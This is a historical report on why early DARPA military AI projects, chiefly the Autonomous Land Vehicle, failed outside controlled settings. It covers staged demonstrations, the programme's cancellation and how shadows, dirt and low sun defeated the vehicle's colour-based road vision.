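# Why early military AI systems failed outside controlled settings

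## What the early systems were and where they were supposed to work

In the 1980s the United States military paid for some of the first attempts to use artificial intelligence outside the laboratory. Companies and universities built a vehicle that steered by camera and programs that picked out military targets in images or advised commanders and pilots. Many of these systems worked on a prepared course or a chosen set of data but failed when the light, the ground, the objects in view or the users changed. Much of the work belonged to Strategic Computing, a machine intelligence programme that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993.

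In *Strategic Computing*, the main history of the programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) put the programme's cost at about $1 billion over the ten years, on top of DARPA's other spending on computer research. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew the funding before the two historians had finished. They never got full access to the agency's records, and filled some of the gaps with interviews and with papers that former employees had kept in attics and garages.

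### Why DARPA began the programme

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, the founding plan of October 1983, begins its military case with a radar that failed in battle. The radar tracked aircraft automatically, and its designers had prepared it for evasive manoeuvres, countermeasures and decoys. The opposing side, which owned the same model, began sending aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the centre of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers had to recreate the situation at home, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radar sites, which took several days even as a crash effort. DARPA named neither the war nor the radar, so the story is hard to check.

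DARPA concluded that computers with fixed logic were losing value as combat became less predictable, and that commanders would have to fall back on people whenever something unexpected happened. It wanted machines that could adapt, so the programme started from the same problem that this report examines.

The programme had other motives. Many of its veterans believe that the technology was ripe, with better chips, new computer designs and promising software all arriving together. Roland and Shiman add political reasons: the Reagan administration's arms build-up; the Falklands War, in which "smart" weapons had exposed the vulnerability of a major industrial power; and Japan's Fifth Generation programme, a computing initiative that fed American worries about competitiveness.

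DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, with annual spending rising from $50 million in fiscal 1984 to $150 million in 1986. It set aside only about a sixth of the first three years' money for military applications. The rest was for chips, computer designs, general-purpose software and shared equipment. DARPA chose the applications partly to "pull" this underlying technology forward by setting demands for the laboratories to meet.

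### The three applications

DARPA's first three applications were robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy, according to *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that progress on the three often helped DARPA steer and measure the programme.

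The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was an eight-wheeled test vehicle built by the aerospace company Martin Marietta. DARPA funded it through a contract with the Army Engineer Topographic Laboratories, according to *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration*, a paper by company engineers Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985). For the military application, DARPA described a scout vehicle that could cross up to 50 km of open country, plan its first route from a digital map, correct the route using its sensors, and identify targets on arrival.

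The plan's timetable was ambitious. According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), the vehicle was to drive on roads at 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, and off-road at 5 km/h from 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989. It was to begin avoiding obstacles on the road in 1986, starting with fixed, flat-sided objects about 100 metres apart. It had to handle good and bad roads, changing light, shadows, rough ground and varied vegetation, and carry all its computers on board.

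The Pilot's Associate was software for the cockpit of a combat aircraft. It would take over routine chores, watch for early signs of a malfunction and keep the pilot informed about threats, while the pilot still made the tactical decisions. The pilot would speak to it, and DARPA said its speech recognition would have to work despite noise of up to 115 decibels, acceleration of several times the force of gravity, distortion from the helmet and mask, and changes in the pilot's voice under the stress of combat. DARPA planned to test the software with combat pilots in simulators, then in research aircraft, and finally on instrumented flight ranges, where it would compare pilots' combat performance with and without the software.

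For the Navy, DARPA proposed a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It would display the battle area, rank hypotheses about what the enemy intended, generate possible courses of action, simulate the likely result of each and explain the ranking. Once the commander had chosen a course of action, it would draft the operation plan and compare events with the simulation. The system would be used in an office-like setting, with computers, screens and a staff, but the commander would still face uncertainty from incomplete reports and an enemy who was trying to mislead.

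DARPA later added applications that reused the same technology. AirLand Battle Management was a planning aid for Army commanders. SCORPIUS was a system for interpreting reconnaissance images on parallel computers, which split a job among many processors. ADRIES applied similar methods to radar images. DARPA also worked on smart weapons, munitions that would find their own targets.

The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by a task force of outside experts advising the Pentagon, called DARPA "absolutely right" to develop the technology by working on specific problems. But the task force's members disagreed about how soon any of this would work, and about whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat at all. The task force also urged the military to seek highly visible demonstrations, which gave developers another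 reason to try to impress an audience.

### The computing gap

DARPA's planners saw a shortage of computing power as a main obstacle. They estimated that vision for a vehicle moving at up to 60 km/h would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. The most powerful conventional computers of the day managed 30 to 40 million, so they would have had to be between 250 and about 3,300 times faster. A separate estimate for the vehicle's long-range goals was one trillion operations a second. The hardware would also have to shrink to at most 15 cubic feet and 500 pounds and run on less than a kilowatt.

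One of DARPA's examples was an experimental university robot that could steer itself down a corridor but needed 15 minutes of computation for each metre it moved. To move at walking pace, it would have needed about a thousand times more computing power, even in a corridor, which is easier to navigate than a hillside.

These figures came from scaling up laboratory experiments, on the assumption that outdoor vision required only faster processing. There was already evidence against this. In the 1970s, Hans Moravec of Stanford University had built a camera-guided cart that could cross a room of simple painted objects. Outdoors, according to the National Research Council, it went only about 15 metres before it failed, most often because shadows produced false edges for it to track. A faster computer running the same method would have made the same mistake. DARPA acknowledged that existing programs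 recognised objects only in "highly specific task domains", and that recognition would have to work despite shadows, partly hidden objects and changes of orientation. But it had no estimate of how far recognition needed to improve, as it did for computing power.

### How expert systems and target recognisers work

Most of the programme's decision software consisted of expert systems, programs that draw conclusions by applying rules and facts collected from human experts. The rules and facts are stored in a knowledge base, and a separate part, the inference engine, selects the rules that apply to each case.

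Suppose a ship's system contains the rule "if an aircraft is approaching and does not answer an identification signal, treat it as possibly hostile", and another rule, "if a possibly hostile aircraft comes within missile range, recommend an alert". When radar reports an approaching aircraft that has not answered, the inference engine applies the first rule and adds "possibly hostile" to its list of facts. If the aircraft is also within missile range, the second rule now applies too, and the program recommends an alert. Engineers call each application of a rule a firing. A typical system in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second. DARPA wanted 6,500 rules and 7,000 firings a second for the vehicle's navigation alone, and about 20,000 rules for the carrier system.

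The design lets a user ask for the chain of rules behind a conclusion, and lets an engineer change a rule without rewriting the whole program. DARPA expected the ease of changing rules to help in situations like the one with the radar. It would have shortened the repair but not saved the first four tracks, because somebody still has to notice the new tactic, understand it and write the missing rule.

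Collecting the rules was a large job. The Defense Science Board compared a laboratory demonstration that had 100 rules and a day to respond with a life-or-death application that needed 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. It warned that obtaining those rules might cost more than everything else combined.

A decision aid is an expert system or similar software that assesses a situation or proposes a plan, while a person makes the decision. The Pilot's Associate and the battle management systems were mainly decision aids.

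Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find and identify military objects in sensor data, with or without a human check. A typical recogniser first marks places in an image that stand out, such as a warm patch in an infrared picture. It then separates each candidate from its background, measures features such as size and shape, and compares them with stored descriptions or examples of known vehicles. The output is a label, such as "tank" or "truck", often with a score for how close the match was.

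Much of this work used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. SAR works at night and through cloud, but the pattern of bright points that a vehicle produces can change a great deal with the viewing angle.

The main problem in target recognition is clutter, which is anything in a scene that is not a target but can produce a target-like signal, such as a sun-warmed rock, a farm tractor or the corner of a metal roof. Engineers measure the resulting errors as false-alarm density, the number of wrong detections per square kilometre searched. Even a density of one false alarm per square kilometre yields 500 wrong detections in a search of 500 square kilometres, and a person or another system has to deal with each one.

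### Robustness, brittleness and four kinds of failure

Robustness means keeping acceptable performance when conditions differ from those a system was built and tested on. A system is always robust to some particular change, so a road-following program might handle a new road surface but fail in low sun. Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance, often without warning, just outside the conditions a system was designed for. A person can take over if a program signals that it is failing, but a brittle program may keep producing answers that look normal.

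Operation is uncontrolled when the developers do not choose the place, light, weather, objects or users. An outdoor test can still be controlled. The ALV drove across real hillsides in Colorado, but the National Research Council notes that the programme picked its cross-country routes to exclude obstacles too small for the sensors to detect.

People who call these systems failures may mean any of four outcomes, and only one of them is direct evidence of a robustness failure.

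The ALV's top road speed in 1987 was 20 km/h, far below the 80 km/h planned for 1990. But the project shifted its emphasis to cross-country driving that same year, and a speed target can also be missed because computers are slow or planners guessed badly. The National Research Council reports that ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University program that learned steering from examples of human driving, passed 80 km/h in 1991. Roland and Shiman also judged the Strategic Computing programme against its goal. They concluded that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though they credit it with remarkable technical successes.

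A budget can be cancelled because of poor test results, a new director or a change of priorities, so a cancellation alone does not show that a system failed. Roland and Shiman describe how, by the end of the programme, DARPA's managers had dropped the weaker parts and carried the stronger ones into a new effort called high performance computing.

A system that nobody adopted may still have worked well. In 1984 the Defense Science Board asked whether short tours of duty were disrupting attempts to bring new technology into the field, since the officer who had championed a system might soon leave for another post. Cost, training and awkward screens can also hinder adoption, and none of these obstacles is evidence of how accurate a system was in new conditions.

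Wrong outputs in the field are the direct evidence of failure outside controlled settings. The radar that lost four aircraft is an example, if DARPA's account is correct. An investigator also needs to know how the program performed in the conditions it was built for, because a program that gives wrong answers there too is just a bad program. Few records allow this comparison. As late as 2002, the National Research Council wrote that most experiments with cross-country vehicles in unknown terrain remained to be done.

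## What the Autonomous Land Vehicle's public demonstrations showed

DARPA and Martin Marietta presented the ALV's progress mainly through staged runs at the company's test site near Denver. The organisers chose the road, distance and date, and set the criteria for success. A successful run shows that a vehicle can do a task at least once, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the vehicle would succeed or how it would handle another road.

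### The road demonstrations

Martin Marietta won the contract in August 1984, and DARPA planned the first demonstration for November 1985. A few months later DARPA added an earlier one for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with congressional budget hearings, according to Roland and Shiman's chapter *Putting SC to Work*. The vehicle only had to follow about a kilometre of paved road with gentle curves. It was allowed to use a stored map of the track for up to a quarter of the distance, whenever the camera software lost the road.

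The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, averaging about 3.5 km/h. It drove 870 metres, or 86% of the course, under visual control and the other 146 metres blind. The navigation software overrode the vision software 18 times, mostly for less than a metre. If those overrides account for all the blind driving, a few of them must have been long. Being allowed to use a stored map made the task much easier, but such a map helps only on a road that somebody has already surveyed.

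Some accounts from the time made the run sound better than it was. The plan published by Lowrie and colleagues set a target of 5 km/h, and *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, by the Army researchers Leighty and Lane (1985), gave that target as the speed the vehicle had actually reached. DARPA claimed that the ALV had gone 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. But the National Research Council mentions a Japanese vehicle that followed roads at up to 30 km/h in 1977, using specialised hardware to track white lines. DARPA's claim holds only if it excludes such vehicles.

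For the November 1985 demonstration, DARPA did not allow the vehicle to drive blind. It had to drive at 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stop at a T-junction, turn around on the spot and repeat the course in the other direction. The engineers added a laser range finder, and the software grew to at least 25,000 lines running on ten processors. Roland and Shiman report that the vehicle passed but often behaved erratically, apparently because the system had become so complex. The distance it drove is uncertain. Leighty and Lane credit it with 5 km at 10 km/h by the end of 1985, but their paper is dated October, so this may have been a forecast.

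The plan for 1986 was a 20 km drive at 20 km/h, with intersections and obstacles on the road. In June the vehicle drove 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h, coping with changes in the road surface and a near-hairpin turn, but it did not yet have to avoid obstacles. The run went so well that DARPA repeated it for the press a few weeks later. In October the vehicle steered around obstacles while staying on the road, and reached 20 km/h on a separate stretch that had none. Martin Marietta's own engineers reported these results in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987). Their abstract combines the longest distance, from June, with the highest speed, from October, as "distances up to 4.5 km at speeds up to 20 km/hr", which a reader could easily take for a single run.

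There was a practical reason to keep obstacles out of the high-speed runs. According to Turk and colleagues, the vehicle could travel as far as 18 metres between processed images at top speed. Its laser scanner had a range of only 20 metres, so the vehicle would have had very little room to react.

In the last formal demonstration, on 5 November 1987, the vehicle averaged 14 km/h, above the required 10, and reached the required top speed of 20 km/h. The 1985 plan had set a harder test for 1987, a 10 km cross-country drive. The vehicle also steered around plastic trash cans in the road at up to 8 km/h, less than half the speed planned for passing obstacles in 1986. Trash cans are easy for a laser scanner to detect because they stand well above a flat road. The National Research Council reports that ditches and ravines, which are below the surface, were still a major problem for robotic vehicles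 in the early 1990s.

### The cross-country runs

The ALV drove across open country in 1987, in experiments separate from the formal demonstration. A team from Hughes, an aerospace company, brought software to Denver in August and again in December. *Autonomous cross-country navigation with the ALV* (Daily, Harris and colleagues, 1988) describes the work as the first time a robotic vehicle had crossed natural terrain using both a map and sensors. The software planned a route on a digital map, and other programs steered around obstacles the sensors detected.

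The off-road trials were harder than any of the road runs, with gullies, rock outcrops, scrub oak and slopes of more than 15 degrees. Over about a year, the vehicle drove routes of several kilometres at 3.5 to 5 km/h and completed about 75% of them, according to the National Research Council. A person in a pickup truck drove the course at 10 km/h. The smallest obstacles the vehicle could detect reliably were two to three feet high. Because the routes excluded smaller obstacles, the council warns against treating the reported speeds as estimates for unknown terrain.

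The 75% figure is still the most useful number from the project because it includes failures. The council does not say why the other runs failed or how many attempts there were, so the figure could come from a handful of runs or from dozens. Even so, a vehicle that completes three runs out of four would pass five demonstrations in a row almost a quarter of the time, so a short series of successful public road demonstrations cannot rule out a fairly high failure rate.

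In *Exploiting Map Plans as Resources for Action*, Payton, one of the Hughes engineers, describes a run that went wrong. The vehicle had to reach a destination without losing radio contact. The planning software chose a route on the map that passed to one side of a rock outcrop, because it predicted that the rock would block the signal on the other side. It then reduced the route to a list of points for the vehicle to reach in order. The steering programs received only this list, without the reasons for choosing each point.

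After the first point, obstacles prevented the vehicle from turning towards the second, and it went around the wrong side of the rock. The team had expected the radio to fail there, but it kept working, so the vehicle could have driven straight on to the third point. Instead, it kept trying to reach the second, whose only purpose was to protect the radio link. Payton writes that the method had seemed effective "on paper and in simulation".

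His remedy was to keep more of the map's information available during the drive. The planning software first divides the map into a grid and gives each square a penalty, which is high where the vehicle might lose contact. It then calculates the route with the lowest total penalty from every square to the destination. The vehicle can look up the best direction from wherever it ends up, so it never has to return to a point that no longer matters. The original method gave bad directions as soon as an obstacle pushed the vehicle off the planned route, and faster computers or better cameras would not have fixed this.

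### How the schedule affected the design

Clint Kelly, who led the project at DARPA, deliberately set an ambitious schedule. He asked vision researchers what they could achieve, decided their answers were too cautious and added about 20%. After they objected, he accepted a compromise that they still thought was too difficult. Kelly also publicised the vehicle and invited journalists to watch it. It became the most visible part of Strategic Computing, so an embarrassing failure could have hurt the whole programme. In December 1985 DARPA added another yearly event, a less formal preview of the technology for the next demonstration. The October 1986 run was one of these previews.

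The order of the contracts made the deadlines harder to meet. The ALV was supposed to use new vision software from universities and research companies, but DARPA signed the first contract for that software in January 1985 and the last in 1986, when Martin Marietta was already at work. The company had nine months to prepare for its first demonstration, so it bought most of the components off the shelf. Its image processor was "not a particularly good machine", in Roland and Shiman's words, but it was available immediately, and one of the University of Maryland researchers helping the company knew it well.

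The engineers began preparing for the June 1986 demonstration the previous December, and practised intensively on one track. In the final two months they carried out more than 400 tests, including 60 runs over the entire course. Practice on this scale allows engineers to fix whatever goes wrong on one road, but it can also hide a lack of robustness, because they may adjust the software to suit that road. The National Research Council notes that the vehicle's first road-following program needed tuning by hand for different roads and conditions. A success rate for the 60 full runs would be better evidence of reliability than the demonstration itself, but Roland and Shiman do not give one.

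Martin Marietta also chose software to pass the next milestone. One program ran quickly because it assumed that the road was perfectly flat, but it was fairly inaccurate and worked only on level ground. An observer from BDM, a company that hosted some of the project's meetings, worried that the demonstrations were encouraging engineers to take such shortcuts. Another contractor, Advanced Decision Systems, wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so the company could not test it even in a parking lot. The speed targets also left little time for research that is best done slowly, such as finding better ways to segment an image into regions like road and non-road.

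Martin Marietta knew it was giving up generality to meet its demonstration goals. In July 1985 it proposed using two vehicles, one for outside researchers and one for demonstrations. The demonstration vehicle "would sacrifice generality in algorithms as necessary to meet demonstration objectives". The company was too busy with its deadlines to make the arrangement work. Researchers who wanted to try their programs on the ALV had to travel to Denver and adapt their code to unfamiliar computers, with little help from the company's overworked staff. Carnegie Mellon University built its own test vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab, where experiments could fail without attracting attention.

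The demonstrations were also useful because they forced the engineers to make cameras, computers, software and engine work together, which exposed faults that separate laboratory tests would probably have missed. In early 1986, for example, the engineers installed a mount that turned the camera as the road curved. The mount made the vehicle swerve back and forth until it ran off the road. They soon fixed the software, but then found that the 40-pound camera stripped the mount's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly, so they had to scrap the mount.

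Bob Simpson, a DARPA programme manager, noticed that Martin Marietta's staff kept their distance from the researchers at first but became eager to work with them after finding out how hard the job was. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon supplied software for planning paths and detecting obstacles. By 1987 Martin Marietta had reorganised the vehicle's programs so that engineers could replace one part without rewriting the rest.

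The engineers could have learned much of this by driving the vehicle regularly without an audience, but separate organisations may have needed a deadline to make them combine their work. Roland and Shiman found that in the research part of the programme, where contractors had no public demonstration to prepare for, very little of the technology was ever combined into a working system or passed on to an application. The demonstrations were useful for finding faults in a complicated machine, but the same runs also had to impress Congress and the press, which gave the engineers a strong reason to avoid conditions in which the vehicle might fail.

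### Why DARPA cancelled the vehicle

On 6 November 1987, the day after the last demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He argued that DARPA had set the requirements without regard to the state of research. As a result, he said, the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show.

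Kanade had an interest in the outcome because his university was developing Navlab with money from the same agency. But his description fits the company's own 1985 proposal and the way it chose its software. It does not mean that the research laboratories had a robust alternative ready. As late as 1991, the Carnegie Mellon team concluded that no single perception system could handle every type of road, let alone every outdoor environment.

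On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the milestones and ended development of the vehicle. From March 1988 Martin Marietta was to maintain it as a test bed for outside researchers. DARPA cancelled that arrangement too in April, a few days after Kelly left the agency, and the company stopped work the following winter.

Roland and Shiman do not connect the decision with any failed run. The vehicle had just passed its demonstration, and the panel objected to how the programme was managed. Technical limits probably mattered indirectly, because the ALV's road vision still depended heavily on light and surface conditions, and a vehicle that could handle unfamiliar roads would have been much harder to give up.

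Money was a more immediate problem. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, which was a lot for computer research though not for a defense project. The test bed would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year, plus about $2 million for related work on planning, vision and sensors. The original contract had already priced a second phase at $6 million for two years, so the annual cost of the vehicle had risen by a third at most. But DARPA had expected a more capable vehicle each year for that money, and would now be paying to maintain the existing one. Few researchers wanted to use it, though some had complained earlier about the lack of access. They were more interested in collecting images from its sensors to study in their own laboratories.

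Wider budget cuts made this kind of spending harder to defend. A budget crisis in 1986 had already cut the number of vehicles Carnegie Mellon planned from as many as five to one. Saul Amarel, who had become head of DARPA's computing office in 1985, objected that different parts of the agency were paying for two sets of vehicles and vision research. The cuts explain why DARPA would want to stop the duplication, but not why it kept Navlab rather than the ALV. Navlab was far cheaper, though, and Carnegie Mellon had offered to build its first two vans for less than $1.2 million.

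The remaining explanation is that the Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. Roland and Shiman report that it showed little interest in the ALV, and that one officer dismissed the vehicle as an easy target because it was huge, slow and white. In 1985, however, Leighty and Lane had written that Army users had "initially expressed a need" for autonomous vehicles, and cited a 1981 study that suggested 100 military uses for artificial intelligence and robotics. Both men worked for Army organisations involved in developing such vehicles, so they had reason to stress the demand. Both accounts can be true, because officers can say they would like a technology without setting a formal requirement for it or paying for its development.

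The lack of a committed user probably mattered most. The Navy and the Air Force gave money and practical support to the battle management software and the Pilot's Associate, and those projects continued. The comparison is imperfect because those systems had different tasks and did not have to drive across rough ground. But with an Army sponsor, DARPA would have had someone to share the cost and a reason to continue after Kelly left.

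DARPA drew much the same conclusion. When it returned to autonomous land vehicles in 1992 with the Demo II project, it shared the cost with the Army and had the Army's full support. But Demo II also relied on demonstrations, and according to the National Research Council, its engineers again tuned the vehicles for particular scenarios, with obstacles selected so that the sensors could detect them.

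## Why shadows, dirt and low sun defeated the vehicle's road vision

The ALV's main road-finding program used colour to distinguish the slightly blue pavement of Martin Marietta's test track from the reddish dirt beside it. Turk and colleagues, who developed the vision software, report that the program worked poorly with shadows or dirt on the road, reflections from a low sun, and patches of new tarmac.

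### From camera image to steering

The vehicle carried a colour television camera that pointed about 17 degrees below the horizon. The vision software divided each picture into road and non-road, traced the boundary between them, and converted points along it into positions on the ground. Engineers called the result a scene model. The navigation software fitted a smooth path to this model, and a third program, the pilot, steered along the path using the vehicle's position and speed instruments.

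The pilot corrected the steering every 40 milliseconds. Lowrie and colleagues estimated in 1985 that the best vision algorithms were about a thousand times too slow to match that rate, so the vehicle had to follow one path while its computers processed the next image.

The width of the track limited how long the software could spend on each picture. The track was about 6 metres wide and the vehicle 3 metres wide, and the engineers wanted the vehicle to stay within half a metre of the centreline. They allowed 0.3 metres for steering errors, plus 2 centimetres per metre of path for errors in vision, position instruments and camera alignment. A path could therefore be at most 10 metres long (0.3 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.5). Each path had to last for two rounds of image processing, so at 5 km/h the software had less than 3.6 seconds per picture. The version used in May 1985 took 2.4 seconds.

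The calculation assumed that the vision software would locate the edges of the road to within five pixels. Lowrie and colleagues admitted that the error in locating them was "extremely hard to model", partly because it varied with local conditions. An allowance of a few pixels is enough for a blurred edge, but if the software labels a shadow as road, it can misplace the edge by metres.

The time limit also favoured simple methods. The vehicle's image processor could very quickly add up weighted colours or replace each value in a picture with one from a table, so the engineers built their road finder mostly from these operations.

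### The "Red minus Blue" method

A colour camera records three numbers for each pixel: the brightness of red, green and blue. The engineers had noticed that the road looked darker than the dirt in the red picture and brighter than the dirt in the blue one. Subtracting blue from red therefore made the boundary stand out. They called the method "Red minus Blue", and it had five steps:

1. Multiply each pixel's red value by 0.5, its green value by 0 and its blue value by -0.5, and add the results to get a score. Green usually added little useful information.
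2. Sample pixels from the part of the picture where the road should be, based on its position in the previous picture.
3. Use the scores of those samples to set a threshold. Label every pixel below the threshold as road and every pixel above it as non-road.
4. Search upwards from the bottom of the picture until a boundary appears, then trace it in both directions. A false horizon stops the trace from continuing into the sky.
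5. Choose up to ten points on each edge of the road and calculate their positions in three dimensions.

An invented example shows how a shadow could defeat this method. Suppose the sunlit road has red, green and blue values of 120, 125 and 130, which give a score of 0.5 × 120 - 0.5 × 130 = -5. Sunlit dirt with values of 150, 120 and 90 scores 30. Real pavement varies from pixel to pixel, so suppose the samples give a threshold of 10. The software labels both surfaces correctly.

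Now a bush shades some of the dirt and reduces all three of its values to a quarter. The dirt is still the same colour, but its score falls from 30 to 7.5. This is below the threshold, so the software labels the dirt as road. In this example, the same thing happens to any dirt that receives less than a third of its normal light.

The method fails because it measures the difference between red and blue, which shrinks as the light fades. An unlit surface scores zero, whatever its colour. The method therefore classifies very dark areas as road if its threshold is above zero.

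The engineers tried to fix this by dividing the blue value by the sum of the red, green and blue values. A shadow that dims all three equally leaves this share unchanged. In the example, blue makes up 0.25 of the light from the dirt and 0.35 from the road, in both sun and shade, so a threshold of 0.30 separates them.

But outdoor shadows do not dim all colours equally. A shaded surface gets most of its light from the sky, which is bluer than direct sunlight. If this changes the shaded dirt's values to 30, 30 and 31.5, its blue share rises to 0.34, almost the same as the sunlit road's, and the software again labels the dirt as road.

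| Surface (invented values) | Red, green, blue | Red minus Blue score | Blue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit road | 120, 125, 130 | -5 | 0.35 |
| Sunlit dirt | 150, 120, 90 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Dirt at a quarter of the brightness | 37.5, 30, 22.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| Dirt in bluish shade | 30, 30, 31.5 | -0.75 | 0.34 |
| Road in bluish shade | 24, 31.25, 45.5 | -10.75 | 0.45 |

The last row applies the same change in light to the road. The shaded road is still clearly bluer than the shaded dirt, so the picture contains enough information to tell them apart. But a threshold halfway between them, at about 0.40, would reject the sunlit road. A single threshold would label all of the surfaces correctly only if it fell between the shaded dirt at 0.344 and the sunlit road at 0.347, a gap smaller than ordinary camera noise.

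Turk and colleagues acknowledged that the blue-share method assumes the light is a similar colour in sun and shade. In practice, the method worked well in very sunny conditions, when shadows caused problems for Red minus Blue. But they found Red minus Blue the most dependable method overall and used it in the formal demonstrations. They do not explain why the blue-share method was less dependable, but noise in dark areas may be one reason. In the example, an error of 3 units in the blue value changes the blue share by about 0.02 for the shaded dirt, four times as much as for the sunlit road.

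The best colour weights also changed with the weather, the season and the camera. An engineer could often choose the weights by hand at the start of a run and keep them throughout. That is practical on a test track, but a scout vehicle could encounter several kinds of weather and pavement on one trip. So the team developed a way to calculate the weights from samples of the road's colour, which made correct sampling even more important.

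### Dirt, repair patches and glare

The engineers changed how they set the threshold at least twice. The first version stretched the scores in each picture to fill the full range, then applied a fixed threshold. This works if the road always fills about the same proportion of the picture, but that proportion changes on a bend or at a junction. The stretching was also too slow on their hardware.

The next version set its threshold by averaging the scores of the sampled road pixels and adding a margin based on how much they varied. Shadows, dirt, potholes and repair patches all distorted the average. The engineers replaced it with a rule that took the highest-scoring samples, typically 15, and used their median score as the threshold. Ordinary pavement scored higher than shadows, potholes and new tarmac, so a few samples from those areas no longer affected the threshold.

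Dirt was the exception because it scored higher than the road. The middle value of 15 samples is the eighth highest, so eight samples of dirt are enough to set the threshold from the dirt's colour. In the invented example, the threshold would jump from 10 to about 30, and roughly half of the sunlit dirt beside the track would count as road.

Dirt on the pavement caused a second problem even when the threshold was right. The software could not distinguish dirt on the road from the bare ground beside it. A strip of mud along one edge would make the road look narrower, and mud across the whole width would look like the end of the road, though a human driver would see that the road continued beyond it.

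Repair patches caused the opposite problem, because new tarmac is safe to drive on but differs in colour from old pavement. The revised rule worked when a small part of the sample came from a patch, but not when all of it did. The threshold would then suit the patch, and the ordinary road beyond it could score too high to count as road.

Low sun caused errors because pavement reflects light more like a mirror when the light arrives at a shallow angle. The camera then records the colour of the sun instead of the colour of the road. A reddish reflection with invented values of 250, 225 and 180 would score 35, higher than the dirt. A reflection strong enough to push all three channels to their maximum would score zero on any surface, and no choice of threshold could recover the lost colour.

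### How one error could lead to the next

At first the software sampled 125 fixed positions in each picture, but on bends some of these fell on dirt or grass and distorted the threshold. The engineers then introduced "power windowing", which took the outline of the road from the previous picture, corrected it for the vehicle's movement, and sampled inside the corrected outline.

This worked better on bends, but it made each result depend on the one before. If the software mistook shaded dirt for road in one picture, the next outline would include some of that dirt. Samples of the dirt could then raise the threshold and make the software label even more dirt as road. The design allows this chain of errors, but Turk and colleagues do not report a run in which it happened.

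High speed made the prediction less useful, because the vehicle moved so far between pictures that the old outline might cover only the bottom of the new picture. The engineers extended the outline forward to a fixed distance, which also reduced the risk of taking every sample from a single stain or shadow. But to do this they had to guess where the road went next. The winner of DARPA's 2005 desert race relied less on such guesses because it sampled colours from ground that its lasers had already measured as drivable.

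The May 1985 software checked its own results. The vision software compared the road width it calculated with the known width of the track and gave a confidence score out of 100. On a 6-metre track, a calculated width of 4.5 metres would score 75. The navigation software combined this score with a measure of how far the new scene model lay from the previous path, and ignored any scene model whose total was below 50.

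The limit was fairly loose. Even at full visual confidence, the navigation software would accept a scene model that was on average up to 0.7 metres from the previous path, more than the half-metre tolerance around the centreline. Lowrie and colleagues found the limit acceptable because it rejected only the most doubtful results. A stricter limit would have caught more errors but made the vehicle rely on its stored map more often.

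These checks were best at catching sudden errors, such as an edge that jumped by several metres. They were less useful when the previous path was wrong, because a new path with the same error would agree with it. The width check also required knowing the road's width in advance, so it would not have worked on an unfamiliar road.

### Shadow boxing

The engineers' most direct answer to shadows was a method they called "shadow boxing". It uses the fact that a picture with strong shadows contains at least two road colours, those of sunlit and shaded pavement. A single threshold classifies everything on one side of it as road, which can include the shadows of bushes and ditches beside the road.

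Shadow boxing instead draws a box around each road colour on a chart of red and blue values, and labels only the colours inside the boxes as road. In the invented example, the box for the sunlit road could cover red values from 105 to 135 and blue values from 115 to 145. The box for the shaded road could cover red values from 15 to 35 and blue values from 38 to 55. The shaded dirt, with a red value of 30 and a blue value of 31.5, would fall outside both boxes.

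The engineers had considered drawing a second threshold line between the sunlit and shaded areas, but its position was too sensitive to noise. The dark parts of the picture contained very little colour information, even with a reasonably good camera. The boxes were also quick to calculate, since each needed only two passes through a lookup table.

Boxes reduce the noise problem but do not remove it. The blue values of the road and the dirt differ by 40 units in the example's sunlight but by only 14 in its shade, so the second box has to be small and accurately placed. A cloud, a different kind of tree or a new camera setting could move the colours out of it. By the time of their 1987 paper, Turk and colleagues had tested shadow boxing but had not used it to drive the ALV, so there is no evidence of how it would have performed on the road.

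Researchers at the University of Maryland instead wrote software that tracked the road through a series of small windows along each edge. It set a separate threshold in each window, so a shadow in one did not have to affect the thresholds in the others. An earlier version, which relied on detecting edges, had driven the ALV over part of the test track at an average of 3 km/h. But if that version lost one edge of the road partway up a picture, it had little chance of finding that edge again higher up.

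### Converting the picture into a road

Even a perfectly labelled picture does not give the distance to the road. A pixel shows only the direction of a point, which could be near or far. To calculate the distance, the software had to assume a shape for the ground, and the engineers tried several.

The May 1985 software used a vanishing-point model developed at the University of Maryland. It treated the first 15 to 20 feet of road as level with the ground under the vehicle. Beyond that, the ground was usually not flat enough for this assumption, so the software treated the road as a chain of flat panels with parallel edges. Parallel lines appear to meet at a point in the distance, and the software used the position of that point to work out each panel's slope. It calculated the nearest panel first and attached each new one to the end of the last.

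The model fails when the edges in the picture do not come from parallel lines. Lowrie and colleagues give the example of a pothole at the side of the road, which makes one edge jagged. The two edges can then appear to meet below the panel instead of above it, and the calculated road folds back over the top of the vehicle. The software looked for this by checking that each point was farther away than the one before. If it found a fold, it discarded the scene model and took another picture. A smaller notch that only gave a panel the wrong slope could pass the check.

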